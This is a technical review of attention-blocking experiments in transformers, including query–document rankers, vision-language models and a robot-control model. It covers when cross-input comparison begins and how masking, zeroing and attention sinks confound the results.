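*LAIT* (Milbauer, Louis and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to build a model for tasks such as checking a claim against evidence. With $c=0$ the model is an ordinary transformer, and with $c=L$ it is a pair of separate encoders, with a later component that combines their outputs. In practice, the model processes both segments together, using a mask in the first $c$ layers that allows only A←A and B←B attention.

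The identity makes the experiment easier to interpret because it means that a prefix block forces the model to do what its lower layers already do if the encode-first hypothesis is true. The identity also gives a way to check the code. If the block is complete, swapping B for another input of the same length must leave every state in $T_A$ unchanged through layer $c$.

#### Positions and shared tokens

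The identity holds only if each input keeps its original position indices. In BERT, a document that normally starts at position 12 must still start at position 12 when encoded alone, or its input vectors will differ. Many newer models encode only the distance between tokens, so B's starting index doesn't matter until B can attend to A. Keeping the indices also means that B still receives a small amount of information about A's length.

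The mask must prevent shared tokens from carrying information between the inputs. Suppose it blocks attention between A and B in both directions but leaves all attention to and from [CLS] open. [CLS] can attend to A in layer 1, and B can attend to [CLS] in layer 2. From $c=2$ on, B's states can then depend on A even though B never attends to A. *MICE* prevents this by stopping the query and document tokens from attending to [CLS] and by stopping the [SEP] tokens from attending to either text. In its stricter masks, [CLS] attends to the query but not the document, which prevents an early comparison in [CLS] itself.

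Blocking only B←A keeps B's stream free of A, as long as no other token relays information from A to B. But A can still attend to B from layer 1, so the comparison may happen in A's stream. *VLA-Trace* therefore blocks both directions for $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot-control model in which image and language tokens can attend to each other.

In a causal decoder, an instruction placed before both inputs cannot attend to either, so A and B can both attend to it without exchanging information. The identity still holds if "A alone" means "A after the instruction". Tokens placed after both inputs cannot pass anything back to A or B, but they can attend to both from the first layer and compare them. Delaying all comparison therefore requires blocking those tokens' attention as well.

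In some recent models, a mask isn't enough to separate the inputs because some layers use recurrence instead of ordinary attention. Li (2026), in *Seeing the Options*, studied a model that chooses which part of a web page to click, given up to 16 small candidate images cut from a screenshot. The model is based on Qwen3.5-4B, in which 24 of the 32 layers use a recurrence that carries information from each candidate into the next. To separate the candidates, Li computed each layer once for the whole sequence and once for each candidate alone, preceded by the shared instructions. Li then took the candidates' states from the separate computations and all other states from the joint one. With no separation, the code reproduced the model's normal output exactly. With separation, changing one candidate left the final states of all the others unchanged.

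#### Something to attend to

Each segment also needs its own separator or start token. The algebra works without one, but the result may not be informative about how the model normally operates. Attention weights sum to one even when none of the available tokens are useful to a head, and trained models often put the spare weight on a particular token, called an attention sink. If the only such token is in A, blocking attention from B to A forces B to put that weight elsewhere. *MICE* assigns the first [SEP] to the query and the second to the document.

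In causal language models, the sink is usually the first token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, split long prompts into pieces that could not attend to one another, while the final question could attend to them all. Each piece then formed its own sink, a pattern that did not occur in the models' training. On tasks that required finding an item planted in about 8,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% without splitting, 94.8% with two pieces and 41.0% with eight.

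Finding an item in one piece hardly requires comparing that piece with the others, so most of this loss must have another cause. Attention sinks are part of the cause. Adding a shared opening that every piece could read improved the results, and its wording hardly mattered, since even line breaks helped. The shared opening didn't close the gap, however. The researchers had also renumbered the positions so that every piece started from zero, which a plain prefix block doesn't do.

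### An example with one route

Suppose a six-layer model judges whether two pictures, A and B, show the same shape. Its accuracy on test pairs is 90%, and chance is 50%. In layers 1 to 3, it encodes each picture. In layer 4, B's tokens attend to A's, and the MLP compares the two shapes. In layer 6, the reader token gets the result from B's tokens. The model has no other way to compare the pictures, so blocking attention between them in layer 4 reduces its accuracy to 50%.

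The table gives its score under four kinds of block on cross-segment attention. The window covers layer $n$ and its neighbours.

| $n$ | Prefix: 1 to $n$ | Suffix: $n$ to 6 | Layer $n$ only | Window around $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The prefix block first fails at $c=4$. The suffix block fails whenever it includes layer 4, so it last fails at $s=4$. The two curves agree, and the single-layer block confirms the result. The latest sufficient start is 3, and the comparison begins in layer 4. The window result covers the right region but spreads it over three layers.

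None of the blocks identifies layer 6, where the model outputs its answer, because the reader token attends to B there without any cross-segment attention. The prefix and suffix curves agree here because the model has only one route. If a model has two, the curves can point to different layers.

### From "no loss" to "no comparison yet"

Suppose a complete prefix block on layers 1 to $c$ does not reduce a real model's performance on the test examples. It then follows from the identity, without further premises, that the model can do equally well on these examples with its existing weights when it encodes the inputs separately for $c$ layers. Researchers usually want to know what the model does without the block, not just what it can do, and that requires a longer argument.

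Observation: blocking cross-segment attention in layers 1 to $c$ leaves the score unchanged.

1. The block removed the direct exchange between A and B in those layers, and nothing else.
2. The measure would have registered the loss of anything that exchange contributed.
3. No other route, and no later layer, made up for what the block removed.
4. The model tested is the one that the conclusion is about.

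Conclusion: in the intact model, comparison starts after layer $c$.

Blocking attention between A and B through layer $c$ didn't lower the score, so the intact model must start comparing them after layer $c$. If it had started earlier, in a way that affected its answers, the block would have removed that work, nothing would have replaced it, and the score would have fallen. "Comparison" here must mean one that the model uses for its answer, because the activations at one input almost always begin to depend on the other input in layer 1.

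If the first premise doesn't hold, the block may have removed too little. In Li's model, masking the eight ordinary attention layers lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. That drop cannot measure the full effect of sharing information between candidates, because the other 24 layers still carried information between them. A block may also remove too much. If early mixing both helps with the comparison and adds distracting content, blocking it can remove a benefit and a harm of equal size, leaving the score unchanged even though the model has lost part of its comparison.

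The choice of measure matters because a score can stay level even when blocking attention changes the model's behaviour. In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read four candidate solutions, pick the best and give a final answer. They then blocked attention from each candidate to the earlier ones. In one setting, the accuracy of the final answers fell only from 45.1% to 43.8%, but the model picked the same candidate as before in just 28.8% of cases, close to the 25% expected from random choice.

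The change in choices proves that the block had a large effect that didn't show up in accuracy. The model may have lost a comparison, but unfamiliar hidden states could also have disturbed its choices. An effect can also go unnoticed simply because the test set is small. With 400 yes-or-no questions and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a one-point loss would be easy to miss.

The third premise is the hardest to defend for a prefix block, because the method leaves the later layers open. A's information stays in A's stream, and B can read it in layer $c+1$ instead of layer 2. For example, a model might normally compare its inputs in layer 2 but have a head in layer 8 that can do the same job when the earlier comparison is blocked. A prefix block on layers 1 to 4 would not lower this model's score, yet the conclusion that comparison starts after layer 4 would be false. Relay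 tokens, and readers that compare the inputs themselves, can also preserve the score if the mask leaves them open.

Researchers can easily overlook the fourth premise when they train a model with the mask in place. Separating the candidates in every layer of Li's finished model lowered its score by 30.9 points. A model fine-tuned with the candidates separated from the start scored only 1.1 points below the ordinary one. This small loss shows that a model can learn to do the task with the candidates separated, while the answer token can still read them all, but not that the ordinary model was already doing it that way.

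The large loss also doesn't show that the ordinary model depended heavily on comparing candidates in their own streams. When the correct candidate came first, it had no earlier candidates to read, so the separation left its states unchanged. Accuracy in these cases still fell from 92.5% to 70.1%. Li concludes that most of the damage came from giving the model hidden states unlike any it had seen in training. This test alone doesn't prove that, because the later candidates could no longer read the correct one, but the good result after retraining makes the explanation plausible.

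Even with frozen weights, the conclusion covers only the kind of input tested. A ranker might not need attention between the query and document in early layers when the two share rare words, but might need it when the query is phrased in different terms. If the test set contains mostly the first kind of query, the average score will barely reflect a drop on the second.

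## What blocking shows in query–document rankers

The encode-first hypothesis came from work on search rankers, and since 2020 researchers have tested it by blocking attention in trained rankers. These experiments give fairly good evidence about when the result reaches [CLS], but much less about when the query and the document start to interact. This is partly because neither of the two most recent studies reports blocking Q←D and D←Q together while leaving all other attention open.

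### Three stages, proposed in 2020

Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*, worked with the large version of monoBERT. They concluded that it scores a document in three stages:

1. Query tokens and document tokens take in context from their own text, and attention between the texts matters little.
2. The two texts exchange information, and the model picks up signs of a match.
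3. The model combines these signs into a relevance score.

Part of their evidence came from integrated gradients, a method that traces a prediction back to parts of the input. They replaced the part under study, such as the query, with filler tokens and followed the prediction as the real tokens came back. The rest came from blocking. Vast and colleagues, who reused the blocking method in their 2026 study of three rankers, describe how it works. The ranker computes its attention weights as usual, and the experimenter then sets the weights in the chosen block to zero:

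$$\tilde a_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i \text{ may not read } j\\ a_{ij} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Zeroing attention weights after the softmax differs from setting the scores to minus infinity before it. The remaining weights no longer sum to one, and they still depend slightly on the blocked tokens, because the softmax included those tokens' scores.

Zhan and colleagues found that [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation attract much of the attention in most layers but carry little information about relevance. These tokens probably serve as attention sinks. Information passing from the document to the query (Q←D) seemed important to the researchers, but they doubted that the reverse (D←Q) had much effect.

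The evidence came from only one ranker. The gradient analysis used only relevant documents, so it could not show what distinguishes them from irrelevant ones.

### One direction at a time

In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) blocked monoBERT's attention matrix one section at a time. Their queries came from the 2019 to 2022 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The intact model had an nDCG@10 of 0.81, and a random order scored 0.48. A random order can score that high when many candidates are relevant. The table gives the score with each section blocked.

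| Reading token | may not read [CLS] | Q | first [SEP] | D | second [SEP] | any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| in Q | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| in D | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Stopping either [SEP] token from reading anything left the score at 0.81. The paper gives no layer range for these figures, but the blocks probably covered every layer, since cutting [CLS] off from everything lowered the score to exactly the random level.

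D←D is the only single direction that causes a statistically significant drop in ranking performance when blocked. Document tokens then cannot take in context from the rest of the document, and performance falls by 0.14, or about 42% of the model's lead over a random order. Blocking Q←D lowers performance by 0.01, and blocking D←Q lowers it by 0.02.

Each block leaves attention in the opposite direction open, so monoBERT can still compare the texts within whichever one can attend to the other. Those two small losses therefore don't show that the model needs little exchange of information between the texts.

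Two very different rankers would therefore show the same small losses from blocking each direction separately. One doesn't need attention between the query and the document, perhaps because it compares the texts in [CLS]. The other does, but either direction is enough, so blocking both would ruin its ranking. Telling them apart requires blocking both directions at once, and the table doesn't include that test.

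Single blocks can be misleading, as the [CLS] row shows. The classifier takes only [CLS] as input, and the model ranks at random when [CLS] can read nothing, yet no single block in that row causes a loss of more than 0.02. Judged by single blocks alone, [CLS] would hardly need to read the query and would not need to read the document at all. The losses from separate blocks don't sum to the loss from applying them together. In the query's row, the separate losses total 0.04 and the joint loss is 0.15, although some of that may come from leaving the query's positions with no attention output, which never happened in training.

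D←Q may also matter more than 0.02. In the paper on MICE, Vast and colleagues blocked it in a trained MiniLM ranker after already blocking [CLS] from reading the document, and average nDCG@10 on familiar data fell from 63.2 to 49.7 (on a scale of 100). The blocked route to [CLS] may not fully explain this larger drop, because the ranker and the masking method were also different.

Some rankers allow attention between the query and the document in only one direction. *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders* (2023) proposes a ranker in which document tokens can attend to the query, but query tokens cannot attend to the document. MICE allows only the opposite direction. Both designs are workable after training, which is consistent with the idea that either direction is enough for ranking, but doesn't establish what an ordinary ranker does.

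### Blocks from the first layer upwards

The 2026 study by Vast and colleagues adds two rankers and blocks attention cumulatively, from the first layer up to a chosen one. MiniLM has 12 layers and 33 million parameters, and its developers pretrained it to reproduce the attention patterns of a larger model. MonoBERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. MonoBERT-base is a control because it has the same depth as MiniLM and the same pretraining as monoBERT-large.

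The researchers tested all three on 226 TREC queries, which resemble the training data, and on six collections from other domains, including finance, medicine and news. For each query, the model reordered the top 100 passages from the keyword formula BM25. The plots show what percentage of the intact model's nDCG@10 remains. On the TREC queries, even a random order keeps about a third of the score.

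Below is the effect of each block when it covers every layer, along with the layer where the loss begins if the study reports it. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Block | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| D←D | Drops around layer 7, ends far above random | Drops earlier, ends far above random | Drops around layer 9, ends far above random |
| All attention within and between Q and D, TREC | Below random | About random | About random |
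| The same, other domains | Below random | Keeps part of its score | Keeps part of its score |
| [CLS] reading Q or D | Above random | Above random | Below random |
| [CLS] reading anything | Random, with the loss in the last few layers | Random, with the loss in the last few layers | Random, with the loss in late layers |

#### Blocking context within the document

The D←D curve makes it harder to infer starting layers from a prefix block. MiniLM does not need any attention within the document for roughly its first seven layers. Vast and colleagues take this to suggest that context plays no important role in the first layers. If so, this casts doubt on Zhan's first stage, in which those layers are supposed to contextualize the document.

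But the same study concludes from its other methods that attention within each text is prominent in early layers. The two findings are compatible if later layers can make up for the missing context. In that case, the intact model may already process the document and compare it with the query in early layers, even if blocking D←D or Q↔D there causes only a small loss. Anyone who takes a small loss from blocking Q↔D to mean that comparison hasn't started should also take a small loss from blocking D←D to mean that document processing hasn't started, and would have to conclude that the model does neither for half its depth.

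#### Blocking everything between and within the texts

Blocking D+Q←D+Q brings all three rankers down to the random level or below on TREC. This result is not decisive, because the block closes Q←Q and D←D as well as Q←D and D←Q. Word tokens can then read only [CLS] and the two [SEP] tokens, so "bank" in a document about rivers cannot receive information directly from "river". A ranker that needed context within each text, but no early exchange between the texts, would fail this test too.

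Subtracting the D←D curve doesn't isolate the effect of closing Q↔D, because the larger block adds Q←Q as well as Q←D and D←Q, and in the 2025 table, losses from separate blocks don't add up. None of the blocks that Vast and colleagues describe, in the main text or the appendices, closes only Q↔D. The most useful missing experiment would close those two directions up to each layer in turn, leave attention within each text unblocked, and compare the resulting curve with the one for D←D.

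The large block also removes too little to test whether the query and document exchange information. [CLS] can still attend to both texts, and both can attend to it, so it could relay information between them or be where they are compared. That is probably how the two monoBERT models keep part of their score on unfamiliar domains. Vast and colleagues suggest the same, since their other results make it unlikely that the [SEP] tokens carry the information.

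#### Blocking what [CLS] reads

The clearest result is that stopping [CLS] from reading anything does little harm until the block reaches the last few layers, especially in the two 12-layer models. [CLS] can therefore collect all the necessary information very late. This agrees with a 2021 study of monoBERT by Jiang and colleagues. According to Vast and colleagues' summary, that study found that [CLS] starts to gather signs of relevance only after layer 16.

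It is less certain that [CLS] normally collects them that late. Vast and colleagues separately applied each ranker's final classifier to the state of [CLS] after every layer. In MiniLM and monoBERT-large, the predictions for relevant and irrelevant passages stayed nearly identical up to layers 7 and 18, respectively. In monoBERT-base, they began to separate around layer 3 and from then on were close to the model's final prediction. These early readings are rough because the classifier was trained only on last-layer states. Still, [CLS] in monoBERT-base probably starts gathering information much earlier than its latest sufficient start, even though the block shows that it can manage without doing so.

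### Evidence that exchange starts early

Most of the evidence against Zhan's first stage comes from the two other methods in the 2026 study. Both showed early transfers between the texts, but neither closes one block at a time.

Neuron integrated gradients estimates how much each internal component contributes to the prediction. The researchers start from an input in which filler tokens replace the part under study and move gradually to the real input, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. For a component with value $y$, the contribution is

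$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial t}\,dt .$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the prediction $P$ is to the component, and the second how fast the component changes. A component scores highly only if it changes at a point where the prediction depends on it. Zhan and colleagues had explained the score of a relevant passage. Vast and colleagues instead gave the model a relevant and an irrelevant passage for the same query and explained its preference,

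$$P=\sigma(z_+-z_-),$$

where $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the two relevance scores before the final sigmoid $\sigma$. This targets what actually decides a ranking. They then kept the top 1% of components and sorted the attention weights among them into the 25 blocks.

In MiniLM, the ten highest-scoring heads all lie in layers 1 to 7. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025) had already identified eight of them as heads that match query words with document words. It used path patching, which replaces what one component passes to another.

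The information bottleneck works the other way round, by removing as much as possible. Each head gets 25 gates, one per block of its attention matrix, and training adjusts the gates while the ranker's own weights stay fixed. With $z$ for the intact scores of $N$ pairs, $z_\mu$ for the scores with the gates in place, and $g_b$ for how far gate $b$ is open, the training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert z-z_\mu\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_b g_b .$$

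The first term keeps the scores close to the original ones, and the second penalizes every open gate. The final masks kept about 9% of the gates in MiniLM (roughly 320 of 3,600), 15% in monoBERT-base and 21% in monoBERT-large.

None of the resulting losses in nDCG@10 was statistically significant, but all twelve scores on the four TREC sets fell, by 0.01 to 0.03, which suggests that the losses were not random noise. The masks preserve most of each ranker's ability, but probably not all of it.

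For studying timing, the bottleneck has an advantage over blocking one direction because it closes thousands of routes at once, leaving few alternatives. It also penalises early and late open gates equally, so if the surviving late exchange could replace the early exchange without loss, the penalty would favour closing the early gates. But in nine of MiniLM's ten top heads, the early gates stayed open in at least one direction between the texts.

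That argument is limited because the training finds one small set of gates that is enough, and the intact model may rely on others. The researchers also chose the final cutoff for each model by hand, and they had trouble making the method work on monoBERT-large, the model that Zhan and colleagues studied.

The study's detailed results rule out a first stage in which the query and document stay separate, but its closing discussion of future rankers again describes "independent contextualization across the first layers". The detailed results deserve more weight because they contain the evidence.

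### Exact words first, related meanings later

Early exchange between the query and document makes sense if a ranker matches identical words first and meanings later, since matching meanings requires context. *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (2019) emphasized matches between paraphrases. Vast and colleagues later looked for matches in both wording and meaning.

For every head, they took the largest attention weight that each query token gives to any passage token and averaged these maxima. They did the same for attention from the passage to the query, then compared the results for relevant and randomly drawn passages. A head that detects matches should concentrate its attention on a few tokens when the passage is relevant and spread it out otherwise. To tell exact matches from semantic ones, they measured how much of the attention between the two texts went to identical tokens.

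| Ranker | Layers of the clearest exact-match heads | Layers of likely semantic heads |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (12 layers) | 4, 7 | 9 |
| MonoBERT-base (12 layers) | 3, 4 | 8, 9 |
| MonoBERT-large (24 layers) | 11, 15 | 15, 17 |

Exact matching tends to come before semantic matching in all three, though layer 15 of monoBERT-large has both. This order fits the D←D curves, where blocking attention within the document starts to hurt ranking in the middle layers, at or shortly before the layers where semantic matches appear.

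The heads also provide evidence about Zhan's first stage, but it differs by model. In the two 12-layer rankers, heads that detect matches occur in almost every layer from 1 to 10. In monoBERT-large they occur mostly from layer 9 onwards, which is consistent with an early stage with little matching. The main evidence against such a stage in that model is a head in layer 1 that scored highest by the gradient method. The bottleneck kept a transfer between the texts in this head, but its attention pattern does not look like matching. So the three-stage account may be roughly right about the ranker Zhan and colleagues based it on and wrong about the smaller ones.

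How does a head find matches at all? Vast and colleagues propose an answer in both papers. Suppose a query token's vector is the sum of a part $\bar q$ that all query tokens share and a part $x_i$ for its own meaning, and a document token's vector is likewise $\bar d+y_j$. If $W$ is the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights, the attention score between them is approximately

$$\bar q^{\top}W\bar d+x_i^{\top}W y_j .$$

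The first term is the same whatever the tokens mean, and it can steer the head towards the other text. The second is large when the two meanings fit. A matching head should therefore have a larger first term for a query token and a document token than for two document tokens, and its $W$ should give high scores to similar vectors. They tested the condition on $W$ by decomposing it into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$ and computing $\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_k\cdot v_k$. This sum equals the trace of $W$, so it is large when vectors tend to score highly with themselves. Most, but not all, of the heads they had identified met both conditions.

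These patterns are correlations, and heads that look alike on easy comparisons can behave differently on hard ones. The researchers also replaced the random passages with irrelevant ones that BM25 had retrieved, which share many words with the query. The two clearest heads of monoBERT-large then no longer stood out, though those of the smaller rankers mostly still did.

### Whether the query has to read the document

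The same four researchers wrote the 2025 and 2026 papers but reached different conclusions about Q←D. In 2025, Vast and colleagues questioned Zhan's view that this direction is important, because blocking it caused only a small loss, and they emphasized D←Q instead. In 2026, they called the two directions equally important in the early and middle layers. They also gave Q←D a later role, in which relevance information gathers in the query's tokens after the matching and before it reaches [CLS]. In MiniLM, [CLS] then reads mostly from the query, while in the monoBERT models it reads from both texts.

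Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The 2025 table shows how much worse monoBERT ranks when only Q←D is blocked and D←Q can take over. The gradient method estimates how much Q←D contributes when nothing is blocked. A direction can contribute a great deal in the intact model, yet blocking it may barely hurt ranking if the other direction can compensate.

The 2025 figures were a poor basis for preferring D←Q, since the scores were 0.80 with Q←D blocked and 0.79 with D←Q blocked, and neither loss was significant. The 2026 study doesn't describe a new test that blocks only Q←D, so its more favourable assessment of that direction is based on the gradients, the bottleneck and the attention patterns.

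## Separating the blocked content from the lost attention weight

A block on attention between two inputs is most informative when it removes only the exchange between them, but no block does exactly that. When a token can no longer attend to the other input, the attention weight it placed there either shifts to other positions or is lost. Both change the token's state in ways unrelated to the other input's content. The size of this side effect depends on how the experimenter blocks attention, and papers use "blocking" to describe several different operations.

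### Four ways to remove 0.3 of the attention

Take one attention head and one token $i$ in B. Let $m$ be the attention mass that $i$ gives to A. Let $\bar v_A$ be the average of A's value vectors, weighted by how much $i$ attends to each, and $\bar v_R$ the same average over all the remaining tokens. Before the output matrix $W_O$, the head computes

$$o_i = m\,\bar v_A+(1-m)\,\bar v_R .$$

Suppose $m=0.3$ is spread unevenly over three tokens of A, and the other 0.7 goes to two tokens of B and B's separator. The table shows this row of attention weights under four operations, where $u_A$ is the plain average of A's value vectors and $s_A$ is their average under the shuffled weights.

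| Operation | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | B₁ | B₂ | [SEP] | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | $0.3\,\bar v_A+0.7\,\bar v_R$ |
| Mask before the softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | $\bar v_R$ |
| Zero after the softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | $0.7\,\bar v_R$ |
| Spread evenly over A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | $0.3\,u_A+0.7\,\bar v_R$ |
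| Shuffle within A | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | $0.3\,s_A+0.7\,\bar v_R$ |

If a token gives 30% of its attention to A, masking A before the softmax, as Geva and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues do, multiplies the remaining weights by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The output changes by $0.3(\bar v_R-\bar v_A)$, where $\bar v_A$ and $\bar v_R$ are the attention-weighted averages of the value vectors in A and in the rest of the input. The token loses A's content and gets more of everything else. Zhan and colleagues instead zeroed the weights after the softmax in their ranker, which changes the output by $-0.3\,\bar v_A$. The token then gets no extra content from B, but its attention output is 30% shorter than under the mask.

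Spreading or shuffling the attention weights within A keeps their total at 0.3, but the token's query no longer determines which tokens in A get the most weight. These operations therefore test whether the distribution of attention within A matters, not whether attending to A matters at all.

### The leak in zeroing after the softmax

*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows how the two kinds of removal are related: a mask inside the softmax equals zeroing the weights afterwards and then dividing the rest by their sum. That division matters more than it seems to. Write $Z_A$ for the sum of $\exp(s_{ij})$ over A's tokens, where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, and $Z_R$ for the same sum over the remaining tokens. For a token $j$ that $i$ may still read, the weight is

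$$\underbrace{\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{Z_R}}_{\text{mask before}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{Z_A+Z_R}}_{\text{zero after}} .$$

The keys of the hidden tokens drop out of the first expression but stay in the second. Suppose we replace A with an input that fits $i$'s query badly, so that $m$ would be 0.05 instead of 0.3. Under a mask, nothing changes at $i$. If we instead zero the weights on A after the softmax, the remaining weights add up to 0.95 instead of 0.7, and the output grows by 36%. Token $i$ has copied nothing from A, but the length of its attention output still depends on how well A matched its query. This leak is especially harmful in a study of how a model compares inputs. A prefix block that zeroes weights after the softmax is therefore also not equivalent to encoding the inputs separately.

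Vast and colleagues measured how much a model can do with this leak. In every layer of MiniLM, their 12-layer ranker, they zeroed the attention weights from [CLS] to all other tokens, so that [CLS] could read only itself. MiniLM kept around 80% of its normal performance across all the datasets, even though its ranking should have become random.

Masking before the softmax would have prevented this. When [CLS] can attend only to itself, the softmax gives it a weight of exactly 1, whatever the query and the document contain. [CLS] would then end in the same state for every document, and every document would get the same score. Any performance above the random level must therefore have come through the leak, which is the weight of [CLS] on itself in each head and layer. This weight is a single number that is small when other tokens attract attention and large when they don't.

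To check this, the researchers removed all attention in the model except that one weight and raised it from 0 to 1 for a query paired with an unrelated document. MiniLM's predicted relevance rose with the weight (a correlation of 0.92). The correlation was 0.73 for monoBERT-base, whose predictions didn't rise steadily, and 0.14 for monoBERT-large. The researchers suggest that MiniLM detects signs that a document is irrelevant and predicts "relevant" when there are none. The leak itself follows from arithmetic, but this explanation is tentative because it rests on one query–document pair, and a MiniLM trained on harder irrelevant passages predicted "relevant" at any weight.

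The same researchers used this procedure for all their cumulative blocks in rankers. The leak doesn't affect their finding that [CLS] can collect what it needs in the last few layers, because that block also stopped [CLS] from reading itself, so no weight could vary. Blocks that left some weights open, such as those on attention within the document, may understate the damage. Vast and colleagues expect the leak to be smaller in those blocks, but they didn't measure it.

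### Removing a token that carries no information

Masking before the softmax stops information about the blocked tokens from leaking through the softmax denominator, but it can still disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the input's content. For example, an attention sink can contribute nearly the same vector whatever the input is, so blocking it changes the network's activations while removing almost no information about the input.

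Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, studied such a token in the robot-control model $\pi_{0.5}$. It stands at the very start of the sequence, before the camera images and the instruction, and in 12 of the 18 layers it draws more attention from the tokens for the robot's planned movements than either the images or the instruction does. They edited it in three ways, from 15 starting situations, and measured how far the planned movements shifted:

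| Edit to the start token | Median change in the planned movements |
|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero, keep all attention weights | 0.238 |
| Mask it before the softmax | 0.036 |
| Swap in its value vector from another situation | 0.003 |

For scale, planning twice from the same situation with different random noise gives a difference of about 0.33. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the method of setting a value vector to zero, which has the same effect on a layer's output as zeroing all the attention to that token after the softmax. The swap shows that the token carries almost nothing specific to the situation. Zeroing has a large effect because it removes a constant, so this edit alone would wrongly suggest that the model relies heavily on what the token carries.

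Masking had a much milder final effect than zeroing, but Zheng and colleagues found that its immediate change to the attention output was on average nearly twice as large (5.67 against 2.96). The tokens that inherit the weight therefore don't supply a vector similar to the blocked one, which might have explained the milder effect. That effect has no explanation yet, and the size of the immediate change was evidently a poor guide to it.

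*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) separates interventions on what a heavily attended token carries from interventions on where attention goes. Blocking attention from B to A changes both. If A contains a separator or another token that B's heads use as a constant, B loses that constant along with A's content.

### Matching shapes across two images

*Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang's study of vision-language models, contains the most careful attempt so far to pull these effects apart in a task that requires comparison. The model has to match a marked reference in the first image to one of four candidates in the second, so guessing gives 25%. There are three main versions:

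- **Exact copies.** The second image contains the same four irregular shapes as the first, at new positions. Every candidate therefore has a twin in the first image, and only a comparison with the marked shape gives the answer.
- **Same scene.** The reference and the candidates are points in two views of one scene, taken from a collection called HPatches.
- **Same kind of object.** The points lie on two different objects of the same kind, such as two birds, taken from a collection called SPair-71k. This is semantic matching.

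The encoder processes each image separately, and the first image comes earlier in the sequence, so the comparison must happen either when tokens of the second image attend to the first or at a later position, such as the question or the answer.

Zhang looked for the attention heads that read the first image. Using separate development items with exact copies, Zhang scored every head by how strongly each candidate's tokens attended to the corresponding region of the first image, then blocked the top-scoring heads from reading that image. Zhang also used the development items to choose how many heads to block, which gave 32 heads in layers 1 to 24 of Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 heads in layers 3 to 23 of InternVL3.5-8B. This block is much narrower than a prefix block because it affects only these heads and only the direction from the first image to the second.

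On 1,000 test items with exact copies, blocking these heads lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 15.2 percentage points and InternVL3.5-8B's by 24.2. Both drops were larger than those from blocking 95% of 20 random sets of heads in the same layers. Blocking the same heads from attending within the second image lowered scores much less.

Zhang also measured the length of the models' hidden states after the block and compared it with the normal range, defined as the 1st to the 99th percentile in unmodified runs. This check is worthwhile because interventions can put a model into states that don't occur naturally, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found for three common types of intervention on hidden states in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates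 pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs, because the experimenter then observes behaviour that the intact model never shows. They didn't test attention blocking, but the same concern applies. The block pushed 53% of the 1,000 items out of the normal range in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 1.9% in InternVL3.5-8B.

### Removing, spreading and shuffling compared

Zhang therefore repeated the experiment on 500 items per task with all three operations, each applied after the softmax. "Block" removed each token's attention to the first image, while "spread" and "shuffle" kept the total and changed only where in that image it went. As controls, Zhang applied the same operations to ten random sets of heads from the same layers and to three sets that gave the other image about as much attention as the chosen heads did.

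The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the drop on the items whose hidden states stayed in the normal range under that operation. The last column shows the largest drop from any control set under any operation.

| Model and task | Normal accuracy | Block | Spread | Shuffle | Largest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, exact copies | 41.2 | 17.4 (3.1) | 17.2 (18.0) | 18.2 (19.3) | 3.6 |
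| Qwen3-VL-8B, same scene | 76.2 | 21.2 (20.9) | 32.2 (31.8) | 31.8 (31.4) | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, semantic | 46.6 | 3.6 (3.8) | 2.2 (2.4) | 3.2 (3.7) | 2.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, exact copies | 48.6 | 22.4 (22.2) | 20.2 (19.9) | 22.0 (22.0) | 6.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, same scene | 53.6 | 16.2 (14.9) | 16.8 (16.2) | 14.6 (12.6) | 4.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, semantic | 34.8 | −0.6 (−0.6) | −0.8 (−0.8) | −0.6 (−0.6) | 1.0 |

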